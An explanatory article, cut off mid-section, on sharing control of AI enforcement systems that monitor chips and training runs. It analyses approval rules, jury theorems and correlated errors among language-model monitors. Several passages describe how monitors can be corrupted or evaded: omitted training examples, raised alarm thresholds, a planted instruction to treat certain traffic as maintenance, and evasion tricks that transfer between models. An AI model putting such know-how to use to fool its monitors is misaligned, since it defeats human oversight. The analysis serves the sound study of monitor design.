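# Multi-party control over AI enforcement systems

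## What an AI enforcement system is, and which powers over it can be shared

An AI enforcement system uses artificial intelligence to detect breaches of limits on AI development, and acts on what it finds. It has three parts: an AI monitor, which examines data on chips, training runs or research and reports suspected breaches; the people and institutions that respond to its reports; and the tools they use, from a written question to an inspection or a command that stops a chip. The limits may come from national law or from a treaty. Most proposals state them in terms of computing power, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

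A government that controlled such a system alone could shut down a competitor's data centre on a pretext, or ignore a breach at one of its own. Multi-party control divides this authority among several approvers (people, institutions or states whose consent counts towards authorising an action or a rule change).

No AI enforcement system is known to be under joint control, and much of the technology is immature. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats a verified regime for restraining AI as something governments may one day want, and writes that the mechanisms for monitoring chips still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of "automated auditors", AI systems that monitor AI development, as low, their grade for tools that lack even a functional prototype.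 The fullest treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist. All these authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, so they have no motive to understate how ready the tools are.

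### An invented case

Suppose a coalition of states has banned all training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a chip performs), the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose. In one member state, a company runs a data centre with 1,600 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The company has declared the site for inference (running finished models for customers). Training a large model there without telling the coalition would be a breach.

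The AI monitor reads the site's activity logs, its power draw and the traffic between its chips. Large-scale training stands out in this data because the chips must exchange so much information, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods explains. One Monday morning, the traffic jumps and stays high, and the monitor reports a suspected training run.

Analysts rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware that both the company and the coalition trust, and the results do not match the log. The analysts record a finding of probable breach and send it to the officials in charge, who authorise an inspection and suspend the site's operating licence. The licence is a signed permission that expires, and without it the chips stop or slow down. The chips stop on Tuesday evening, and inspectors arrive the next day.

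If the inspectors find a half-trained model, the officials confirm the finding and keep the chips off. If they find that the company had only spread one very large model across more chips than before, and that a software fault had corrupted the log, the officials restore the licence. By then the company has lost several days of business and perhaps some customers.

The speed of the decision matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. A hundred times as many chips, running at full speed, would reach the coalition's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same week. If officials needed ten days to agree on the suspension, the model would be finished before inspectors arrived.

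### Five separate powers

Control of the system in this case involves at least five powers, and different people could hold each of them.

*Changing the monitor* happens before Monday. The engineers who train the monitor, update it or set its alarm level could keep it from reporting a friendly company's traffic, or make it report a rival's on weak evidence. The analysts and officials might then all act in good faith and still produce the result the engineers wanted.

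*Seeing the evidence* means access to the logs and traffic data behind the alarm. If the analysts pass on only their verdict, nobody else can challenge it, and the officials who vote on the suspension have to take it on trust. But the material may reveal a company's trade secrets or a state's military work, and each additional person who sees it could leak it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from open sources, warns that a body that gathers such signals becomes a high-value target.

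*Ordering action* covers the inspection and the suspension. *Stopping or undoing action* covers restoring the licence. It deserves separate treatment because an appeal to the same officials who shut a company down is of little use if the company was wrongly accused. This power can also be abused, since its holder could release a guilty ally's chips as easily as an innocent company's.

*Changing the rules* can make all the other powers unnecessary. If someone lowers the compute ceiling to 10²³ FLOP on Tuesday, a run that was lawful on Monday becomes a breach. They can then act against it with an accurate monitor, sound evidence and an order that follows the rules.

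A coalition can share one of these powers and leave another with a single holder. The MIRI draft combines shared and single control. It sets up an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General.

| Power | Who holds it in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Changing the monitor | The technical body develops the verification methods; any council member can veto its decisions |
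| Seeing the evidence | The United States and China each receive everything the technical body collects, unfiltered |
| Ordering action | The technical body alone can pause a monitored training run; the whole council must approve the inspection of a suspected site |
| Stopping or undoing action | The technical body decides when a paused run may resume; any council member can veto the pause |
| Changing the rules | In urgent cases the Director-General alone can change key limits for thirty days; after that the whole council must approve |

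Scher and colleagues justify concentrating some powers by the need for quick decisions, and the invented case supports this reasoning. But one official could tighten the ceiling for a month with immediate effect, long enough to ruin a small data centre, unless a council member vetoed the change. The veto over pauses could instead make enforcement too weak, because a council member could use it to protect a training run in its own territory.

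Sharing a power also protects nobody if one party can get the same result through a power it holds alone. Suppose five states must all consent to a suspension, but one state's engineers maintain the monitor. Those engineers can falsify the monitor's output to create grounds for a suspension.

### Approval rules and default outcomes

A *k-of-n rule* requires the consent of at least k out of n approvers. If five officials decide whether to suspend a licence and three must agree, the rule is 3-of-5. Blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is three in this case. Under a 5-of-5 rule one refusal is enough, so each official is a *veto player*, an approver who can block a decision alone. Under a 1-of-5 rule any official can act alone and nobody has a veto. The rule can differ between powers. For example, the coalition might require three officials to suspend a licence but only two to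 restore it.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the approvers reach no decision, whether because they disagree or because some are unavailable. If a data centre's licence runs until the officials revoke it, a deadlock leaves the chips running, which benefits the company. If the licence expires every week unless the officials renew it, a deadlock stops the chips. The same 3-of-5 rule can therefore protect the company or expose it to a shutdown, so the voting threshold means little without knowing the default. Chips that obey only jointly signed rules would build such a default into the hardware. Under the MIRI draft, the existing rules stay in place if the council cannot agree.

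### Whether enforcement concentrates power

Monitoring on this scale has always needed many people. The United States keeps two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant, and verification of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. Relying on human inspectors also creates a safeguard that nobody had to design, because an inspector can refuse an improper order, resign, or talk to a newspaper. A government that wants to misuse the inspectorate has to take that into account.

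Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard. Until now, people who seize power have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do the same work, and that obeyed whoever controlled them, would let a very small group seize power without it. The group might command the systems openly or have built a hidden loyalty into them.

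Enforcement fits uneasily with this argument because it requires the kind of work that AI could take over. Barnett and colleagues' list of tools for a halt includes tracking key researchers, surveilling their computers and using remote switches to shut down chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff. Following that many people closely would take a large agency of human officers, but a handful of people might be able to do it with an AI monitor. Barnett and colleagues see a benefit in automated auditors, which could catch prohibited activities while preserving privacy, since no outsider would need to read a company's files. But this would also leave no human witness if someone used the monitor against a political opponent.

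Even a global monitoring regime set up by a superhuman AI would need substantial trust and political support, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. This holds in their hypothetical scenario even though they assume that the AI's makers have solved the main technical problems of making AI safe.

Scher and colleagues concede that centralizing AI infrastructure, monitoring training and tracking researchers could all serve authoritarian ends, but they argue that the race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that followed its makers' wishes, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give governments time to build institutions. Where enforcement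 expands state power, they expect multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency to reduce the danger.

The figure of one to ten people is a judgement, and it matters only if someone could build an obedient superintelligence reasonably soon. A reader who doubts this will compare the enforcement system with an ordinary, if very rich, technology industry, and may well find the enforcement system more threatening. Accepting the premise still leaves open who should hold the five powers. The authors' reply covers the three safeguards in a single sentence, although the draft itself includes some multilateral control through the council and its vetoes.

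The timing of limits also matters to the dispute. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Limits can therefore concentrate on large data centres if they arrive before anyone has trained a dangerous model, but after that they have to cover small clusters too, and the enforcement system monitors far more of ordinary life. On this account, delay makes the system more valuable to anyone who might capture it.

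### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons have posed a similar design problem since the 1940s. Feaver (2017) calls it the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a United States Senate committee. For deterrence to work, the weapons must always be available when a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Steps towards one goal can set back the other. For example, if a president lets lower commanders launch on their own authority, an enemy gains less from killing the president, but a confused commander is more likely to fire without cause.

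An enforcement system can fail in the same two ways. *Missed enforcement* is failing to act, or to act in time, against a real breach. *Wrongful enforcement* is acting against a party that has not broken the rules. In the invented case, an extra approver makes officials less likely to shut down an innocent data centre, but more likely to let a guilty one finish its run while they deliberate.

The analogy is loose in one respect that affects design, because officials can restore a suspended licence within minutes, while nobody can undo a nuclear detonation. Failing to catch a training run, however, may be a permanent mistake. Anyone with access to the trained model can copy its files, and Barnett describes proving that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem. This favours making short suspensions easy to order and quick to overturn on appeal. The same reasoning does not extend to military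 force, which Barnett thinks might be necessary in extreme cases, because a mistaken strike is also permanent.

Feaver holds that no single balance is optimal and that each generation has to adjust it as technology and threats change. He also describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find workarounds that the commanders may not know about or fully understand. In the invented case, analysts who are tired of waiting for a third signature while a training run nears its end might telephone the electricity company without it.

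## How many approvals to require

An extra approver can reduce wrongful enforcement but also add to missed enforcement. The size of each effect depends on how many approvers there are, how many must consent, and how often each one judges a case correctly.

Suppose n approvers decide independently, and each approves a given action with probability p. Under a k-of-n rule, the binomial formula gives the probability that the action goes ahead:

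P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, ..., n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j approvers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j of the n approvers approve, and the sum includes every j that meets the threshold.

Take five officials who must decide whether to suspend a data centre's licence. If the company has broken the rules, each official approves the suspension with probability 0.9. If it has not, each approves with probability 0.1. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a justified suspension goes through if exactly four officials approve, which has probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.32805, or if all five do, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59049. The total is 0.91854. The same sum for each threshold gives:

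| Approvals required | Suspension follows a real breach | Suspension follows no breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.410 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.081 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.0005 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.00001 |

If any one of the five officials can act alone, the system shuts down 41% of the innocent companies that come before it. If all five must agree, it almost never shuts down an innocent company, but it fails to act on 41% of real breaches because one official's mistake can block action. The probabilities that an official approves action, 0.9 for a real breach and 0.1 for an innocent company, are assumptions because nobody has yet done this job.

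The 3-of-5 row is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its two premises, that voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these premises, a majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. In the example, one official is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. If each official were right only 40% of the time, adding officials would make a majority less reliable, and a majority of five would be right 32% of the time.

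The premise of equal ability matters when a coalition adds seats for political balance. Suppose it starts with three officials who are each right 90% of the time and adds two who are right 60% of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote then falls from 97.2% to 94.3%. Dietrich and Spiekermann also warn that members of large bodies may feel less responsible for the result and put less effort into judging correctly.

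### Weighing the two errors

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose among projects and can err by rejecting good ones or accepting bad ones. They argued that an organisation's structure affects how its members' individual errors add up. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any unit can accept a project alone. A five-level hierarchy corresponds to the bottom row of the table and a five-unit polyarchy to the top row.

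A committee can require any number of approvals in between. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best committee size and level of consensus, and examines how both change with the committee's circumstances. For the five officials, the relevant circumstances are the share of cases that are real breaches and the harm each kind of error does.

Suppose one in ten of the cases that reach the officials is a real breach, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of innocence. Three officials approve a suspension and two refuse. Each approval multiplies the odds of guilt by nine and each refusal divides them by nine, so the two refusals cancel two of the approvals. The remaining approval makes the odds even.

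The choice between a 3-of-5 and a 4-of-5 rule affects only these evenly balanced cases. A coalition should therefore require three approvals if it thinks a missed breach is worse than a wrongful suspension, and four if it thinks a wrongful suspension is worse.

Requiring all five approvals is much harder to justify. If four officials approve and one refuses, the odds are 81 to 1 that the company is guilty, yet a unanimity rule leaves its chips running. That makes sense only if wrongful action does at least 81 times as much harm as a missed breach. A coalition might believe this about a military strike, but it would struggle to defend the same ratio for a suspension it can quickly reverse.

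### Biased approvers

The calculations so far assume that every official judges honestly. If one of the five always refuses, because they represent the suspect or the suspect's ally, the other four must supply all the approvals. The probability of acting on a real breach then falls to 0.948 under a 3-of-5 rule, to 0.656 under a 4-of-5 rule and to zero under unanimity, because the suspect or its ally can veto action. With two such officials, the probability is 0.73 under the 3-of-5 rule and zero under the 4-of-5 rule.

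Barring the suspect from voting partly solves this problem. If all four of the other officials must approve, the success rate is 0.656 instead of zero. However, an ally of the suspect who keeps a seat can still block approval.

An official may also be biased towards suspension. If one official represents a rival who wants the company shut down whatever the evidence, a 3-of-5 rule needs only two more approvals. The probability of suspending an innocent company rises from 0.0086 to 0.052, about six times as high. Under a 4-of-5 rule it rises from 0.0005 to 0.0037, and under unanimity it is still only 0.0001. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder for a hostile official to get an innocent company suspended, but easier for a friendly official to block a justified suspension. A coalition that expects one of each has a reason to avoid the lowest and highest thresholds.

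### Evidence that misleads everyone

The formula also assumes that officials make their mistakes independently. But in the invented case, a software fault might have corrupted the company's log, and every official would then have read a finding based on the same faulty log.

Suppose that 2% of innocent cases produce a false report so convincing that all five officials approve. The probability of suspending an innocent company is then 0.02 plus 0.98 times the figure in the table, which comes to 2.8% under a 3-of-5 rule, 2.05% under a 4-of-5 rule and 2.001% under unanimity. Raising the threshold removes nearly all the errors that officials make separately, but no value of k brings the total below 2%, and neither does appointing more officials to read the same report.

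Secret ballots do not make votes independent in the sense Condorcet's jury theorem requires, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still be subject to the same influences. They share evidence, such as a witness's account, and often concepts and methods. Noise or heat in the room can also impair everyone's judgement at once. So if one voter is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. The same may hold for several AI monitors built in similar ways.

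Dietrich and Spiekermann give a version of the theorem that allows for this. It requires only that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them, rather than that voters are competent in every case. Majority votes by larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy now approaches a limit below 100%. The limit is the probability that the circumstances point voters towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. For innocent companies in the example, the limit is 98%. Detection of real breaches has a similar limit. If companies hide one breach in twenty so well that the log looks normal to everyone, no voting rule will catch more than 95% of breaches.

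Raising the limit requires new evidence rather than more people reading the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. In an enforcement system, one official might rely on the monitor's report, another on an electricity meter that the coalition installed itself, and a third on the results of rerunning the company's logged work. A fault in the log would then be less likely to mislead all three officials. All three sources could still be unreliable, because a company might tamper with the meter as well as the log, just as something about the patient could make every test unreliable.

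Discussion among the officials gives each of them more information, which usually improves individual judgement. But it also makes their judgements more alike, and it can spread misleading evidence from one official to all the others.

### Delay and the costs of deciding

The table doesn't include how long officials take to respond. Suppose all five officials will approve a suspension, and their response times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. Then half of all responses arrive within 17 hours, and one in twenty takes three days or more.

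The first approval arrives after an average of one fifth of a day, because any of five people can supply it. The second takes another quarter of a day, because four people remain, and so on. The average wait for k approvals is therefore

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + ... + 1/(n − k + 1) days.

Collecting three of five approvals takes 0.78 days on average, collecting four takes 1.28 days, and collecting all five takes 2.28 days, so requiring the last official's approval adds a full day.

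Errors and delays compound. If each of five officials independently approves a justified suspension with probability 0.9, and response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one day, the probability of having enough approvals by the end of the first day is 63% under a 3-of-5 rule, 29% under a 4-of-5 rule and 6% under unanimity.

Whether the delay from requiring more approvals matters depends on how fast the breach proceeds. The training run in the invented case needed a week to reach the coalition's ceiling. If officials took one day on average to respond, even unanimous approval would usually arrive in time. If they took three days on average, three approvals would take a mean of 2.4 days and all five would take 6.8, almost the whole week. These figures are probably optimistic, because a public holiday or a network failure can delay several officials at once.

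Officials' time also costs money, and Sah and Stiglitz list the time committees take as a drawback. Sah (1991, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*) makes a comparison with engineering, where the Moore–Shannon theorem shows that a completely reliable system can be built out of unreliable components. He points out that this requires infinitely many components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

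In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock base a theory of voting rules on costs of this kind. They ask which rule a person would choose for his group before he knows what it will have to decide. He faces both the cost of reaching decisions and what they call external costs, the harm he expects from decisions that others make against his wishes. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to consent. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that these costs are lowest when everyone must agree, and that a rational person would always support unanimity if the cost of reaching decisions were negligible.

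The second cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the next chapter, they argue that this cost rises with the share of the group whose consent the rule requires, most steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for a concession. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. In their view, the cost of deciding is the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

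Enforcement systems have a second reason to require less than unanimity. In this theory, external costs come from collective action, so a group that does nothing imposes none. But when a state trains a dangerous model in breach of an agreement, the coalition's failure to act harms other states. Even if the five officials could decide instantly and for free, unanimity would still let 41% of real breaches through. A state choosing a rule in advance has to consider both how often others might harm it by breaching the agreement and how often they might wrongly accuse it.

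### Strategic voting under unanimity

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, dispute the impression that requiring a unanimous jury to convict in criminal trials best protects the innocent.

When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who wants the correct verdict should therefore ask what she would believe if everyone else had voted guilty. That many guilty votes would be strong evidence, perhaps strong enough that she votes guilty too, even though the evidence as she sees it points to innocence.

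If every juror always did this, guilty votes would give no information about the evidence, and she would have no reason to defer to them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no juror can do better by changing her own behaviour. In it, jurors who see signs of guilt vote guilty, and jurors who see signs of innocence sometimes vote guilty too.

Their method can be applied to the five officials. Assume that guilty and innocent cases are equally common, that both errors are equally harmful, and that each official's private evidence is right 90% of the time. Let s be the probability that an official whose evidence points to innocence approves the suspension anyway. Each official then approves a justified suspension with probability 0.9 + 0.1s and an unjustified one with probability 0.1 + 0.9s. In equilibrium, the four approvals of the others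 must exactly offset the official's own evidence, which favours innocence by nine to one:

((0.9 + 0.1s) / (0.1 + 0.9s))⁴ = 9

The solution is s ≈ 0.498, so officials who see evidence of innocence still vote to suspend about half the time. All five approve the suspension of an innocent company with probability 0.050, compared with 0.00001 if they voted sincerely. They fail to suspend a guilty one with probability 0.227. Under a 3-of-5 rule with the same assumptions, officials have no reason to vote insincerely, and both errors are less likely, with a probability of 0.0086 each.

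In the same calculation, the wrongful suspension rate rises with the number of officials, from 2.9% for three to 5.0% for five and 6.7% for ten. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a larger jury may likewise be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the argument in a laboratory. Subjects faced a jury-like problem in which each person had some private information about the right answer. Groups of three or six needed either a majority or unanimity to "convict", and some groups deliberated before voting.

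Individual subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own information indicated that the defendant was probably innocent. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicted.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both findings with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. To see how mistakes could protect the innocent, suppose the five officials follow the strategy calculated above, but one intended approval in ten turns into a refusal through carelessness or second thoughts. Under unanimity, a single refusal blocks the action, so the wrongful suspension rate drops from 5.0% to 2.9%, and the success rate against real breaches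 drops from 77% to 46%. On this account, unanimity does protect the innocent, but largely because it makes any action difficult.

Real officials may not reason strategically. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that people may be unable or unwilling to do the reasoning, or may care about voting honestly for its own sake. The second motive should matter most in large electorates, where one vote almost never decides the outcome, so it is less reassuring for a panel of five. If the officials vote sincerely under a unanimity rule, each has a 66% chance of casting the deciding vote in a real breach, because that is how often the other four all approve.

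The model also leaves out that real jurors talk before they vote and that a split jury usually leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds each of these features and identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is again an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. When a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote also matters if all the others vote to acquit, because her guilty vote would prevent the acquittal. She can no longer assume that her vote counts only when everyone else believes in guilt.

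An enforcement system could copy both features by letting officials compare evidence before voting and having them send a refused case back for more evidence instead of closing it. But the suspected training run may continue during the second round.

Discussion helps only if the participants report their evidence truthfully. Jurors who all want the correct verdict have little reason to lie to one another. But a state whose ally is accused may want a particular verdict, and it can misrepresent its evidence before casting a misleading vote.

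## Sharing control of the AI monitor itself

Officials can vote only on the cases that the AI monitor selects. If one state trains the monitor for a whole coalition, its engineers could leave examples of disguised training runs out of the training data, so that the monitor never learns to recognise them. They could also raise the threshold for an alarm in a routine update. If the monitor is a language model, they could add an instruction to treat heavy traffic at certain sites as maintenance.

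A higher voting threshold does not protect against this, because officials never vote on a breach that the monitor does not report, and a false report misleads all of them at once.

### How far people defer to AI findings

The officials could still reject a false report if they examined it critically. The best evidence on whether they would do so comes from medicine, where doctors already review the findings of AI systems.

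*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

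If five officials relied on the monitor as heavily as the very experienced radiologists relied on the AI's suggestions, and otherwise judged independently, a majority would be right 96% of the time when the monitor's report was correct but only 42% of the time when it was wrong. The comparison is loose, because a mammogram rating has more than two possible values and the simulated AI made more mistakes than a usable monitor should. Even so, a panel that is wrong more than half the time when the monitor is wrong is a weak check on it.

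Putting a human analyst between the monitor and the officials may not help. Gaube and colleagues gave people human-written advice and labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). An analyst's summary of a false finding could therefore mislead the officials as much as the finding itself.

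People also defer more to AI when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

Other studies give more grounds for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this kind of deference and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), community forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus moved towards AI models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared. But they were also moving towards the true outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for this, the models had no clear influence.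 The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated.

Enforcement officials would be experts with a stake in the answer, which should make them more critical of the AI's output. But they would need hours of analysis to find a training run in a traffic log, while a radiologist can check an AI's reading by looking at the mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help.

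*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation and give written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and someone can audit a sample of the cases where they agreed. In an enforcement system, analysts would have to study the raw logs before opening the monitor's verdict, which takes time. They would also have to examine a random sample of the sites the monitor cleared to find breaches it missed.

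### Joint, separate and audited monitors

The coalition could instead divide control of the monitor, in one of three ways.

Under the first arrangement, the parties build one monitor together. They choose the training data jointly, review one another's code and approve every update. *Part III* of a report series on tamper-resistant AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that such collaboration makes it harder to hide a backdoor in a chip, because engineers have to justify each design choice to people who don't trust them. It mentions suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened the Dual_EC_DRBG encryption standard. The argument is weaker for an AI monitor, since reviewers cannot read a trained model line by line as they can code. The parties also have no second monitor to catch what the joint one misses.

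Alternatively, each bloc could run its own monitor on the same data. Neither would then have to trust its rival's engineers, but both would need the raw evidence, so secrets could leak from two places. The coalition must also decide what to do when the monitors disagree.

The third arrangement leaves one operator in charge and lets the other parties audit the monitor's training data, test results and logs. This is the cheapest arrangement. The operator can fix a fault within hours, but it can also change the monitor between audits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The scale's designers consider the highest level, which includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, not yet feasible.

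### Two monitors and two rules

Suppose two blocs run separate monitors whose errors are independent. Each monitor catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases.

If the coalition acts only when both monitors flag a site, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of breaches and wrongly acts in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of innocent cases. If it acts when either one does, it misses a breach only when both monitors miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of breaches, but its false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

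A coalition that checks 1,000 innocent data centres every week would get about 20 false alarms a week if it acted on either flag, but one every ten weeks if it required both.

These figures assume that both blocs want an accurate monitor. If one bloc trains its monitor to ignore its own sites, a coalition that acts only when both monitors flag a site catches none of that bloc's breaches, while a coalition that acts on either flag still catches 90%. If a bloc instead sets its monitor to flag every site its rival owns, a coalition that acts on either flag will act against all of the rival's innocent sites. Requiring both flags limits wrongful action to 1% of those sites, the false alarm rate of the rival's own monitor.

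The coalition could require a flag from only one monitor to send a written question or rerun logged work, but flags from both to suspend a site. A bloc that shields its own sites could still prevent their suspension, unless the coalition accepted strong evidence from the rerun in place of the second flag.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Research on language models gives good reason to doubt that two monitors would err independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, from the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures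 were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

If two models monitor for breaches and can answer only "breach" or "no breach", they give the same wrong answer whenever they err on the same case, so how often they do so matters more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models' mistakes overlapped than their accuracy would produce by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The overlap was greater among the more capable models.

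Developers have since replaced most of these models, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on choosing the better of two responses, and counted an error whenever a judge disagreed with the reference answer. On 400 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. By the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

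The two-monitor calculation changes accordingly. If each monitor errs with probability e, the probability that both err on the same case is

e² + ρ · e · (1 − e).

If each monitor misses 10% of breaches, a correlation of 0.56 between their misses raises the probability that both miss the same breach from 1% to 6%. The same calculation with an error rate of 1% gives the probability that both raise a false alarm.

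| The coalition acts when | Breaches caught, independent errors | Breaches caught, correlation 0.56 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 81% | 86% | 0.01% | 0.56% |
| Either monitor flags | 99% | 94% | 1.99% | 1.44% |

Correlation therefore removes much of each rule's advantage. Requiring both flags produces more than five false alarms a week among 1,000 innocent sites, instead of one every ten weeks. Acting on either flag misses six times as many breaches as it would without correlation. The calculation uses a correlation taken from judgements about text and applies it to both breaches and innocent cases. The real correlation for data centre logs could be higher or lower.

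Monitors built by rival blocs would not necessarily make different errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from American, Chinese and European developers on a mix of standard benchmarks. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. In a larger test with 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that if a third or fourth bloc added its own monitor, all of the monitors would still miss some breaches.

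Some pairs of models seem to err independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a monitor with that accuracy would overwhelm the coalition with false alarms if a flag from either monitor were enough to trigger action.

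A coalition that wants separate monitors should therefore measure how correlated the errors are for the pair it plans to use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, advises repeating the measurement after every update and warns that tricks for evading one model can transfer to others. A company hiding a training run would look for such tricks, so the monitors may share more errors on real breaches than on test cases.

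Shared errors are also a problem for audits. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If auditors used their own AI to grade the operator's monitor, they could overlook the breaches that both systems miss, so they need test cases whose answers they already know.

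### Approving an update step by step

Any monitor needs updates because companies will find new ways to disguise training runs. With a joint monitor, the parties could share control of each update in five steps.

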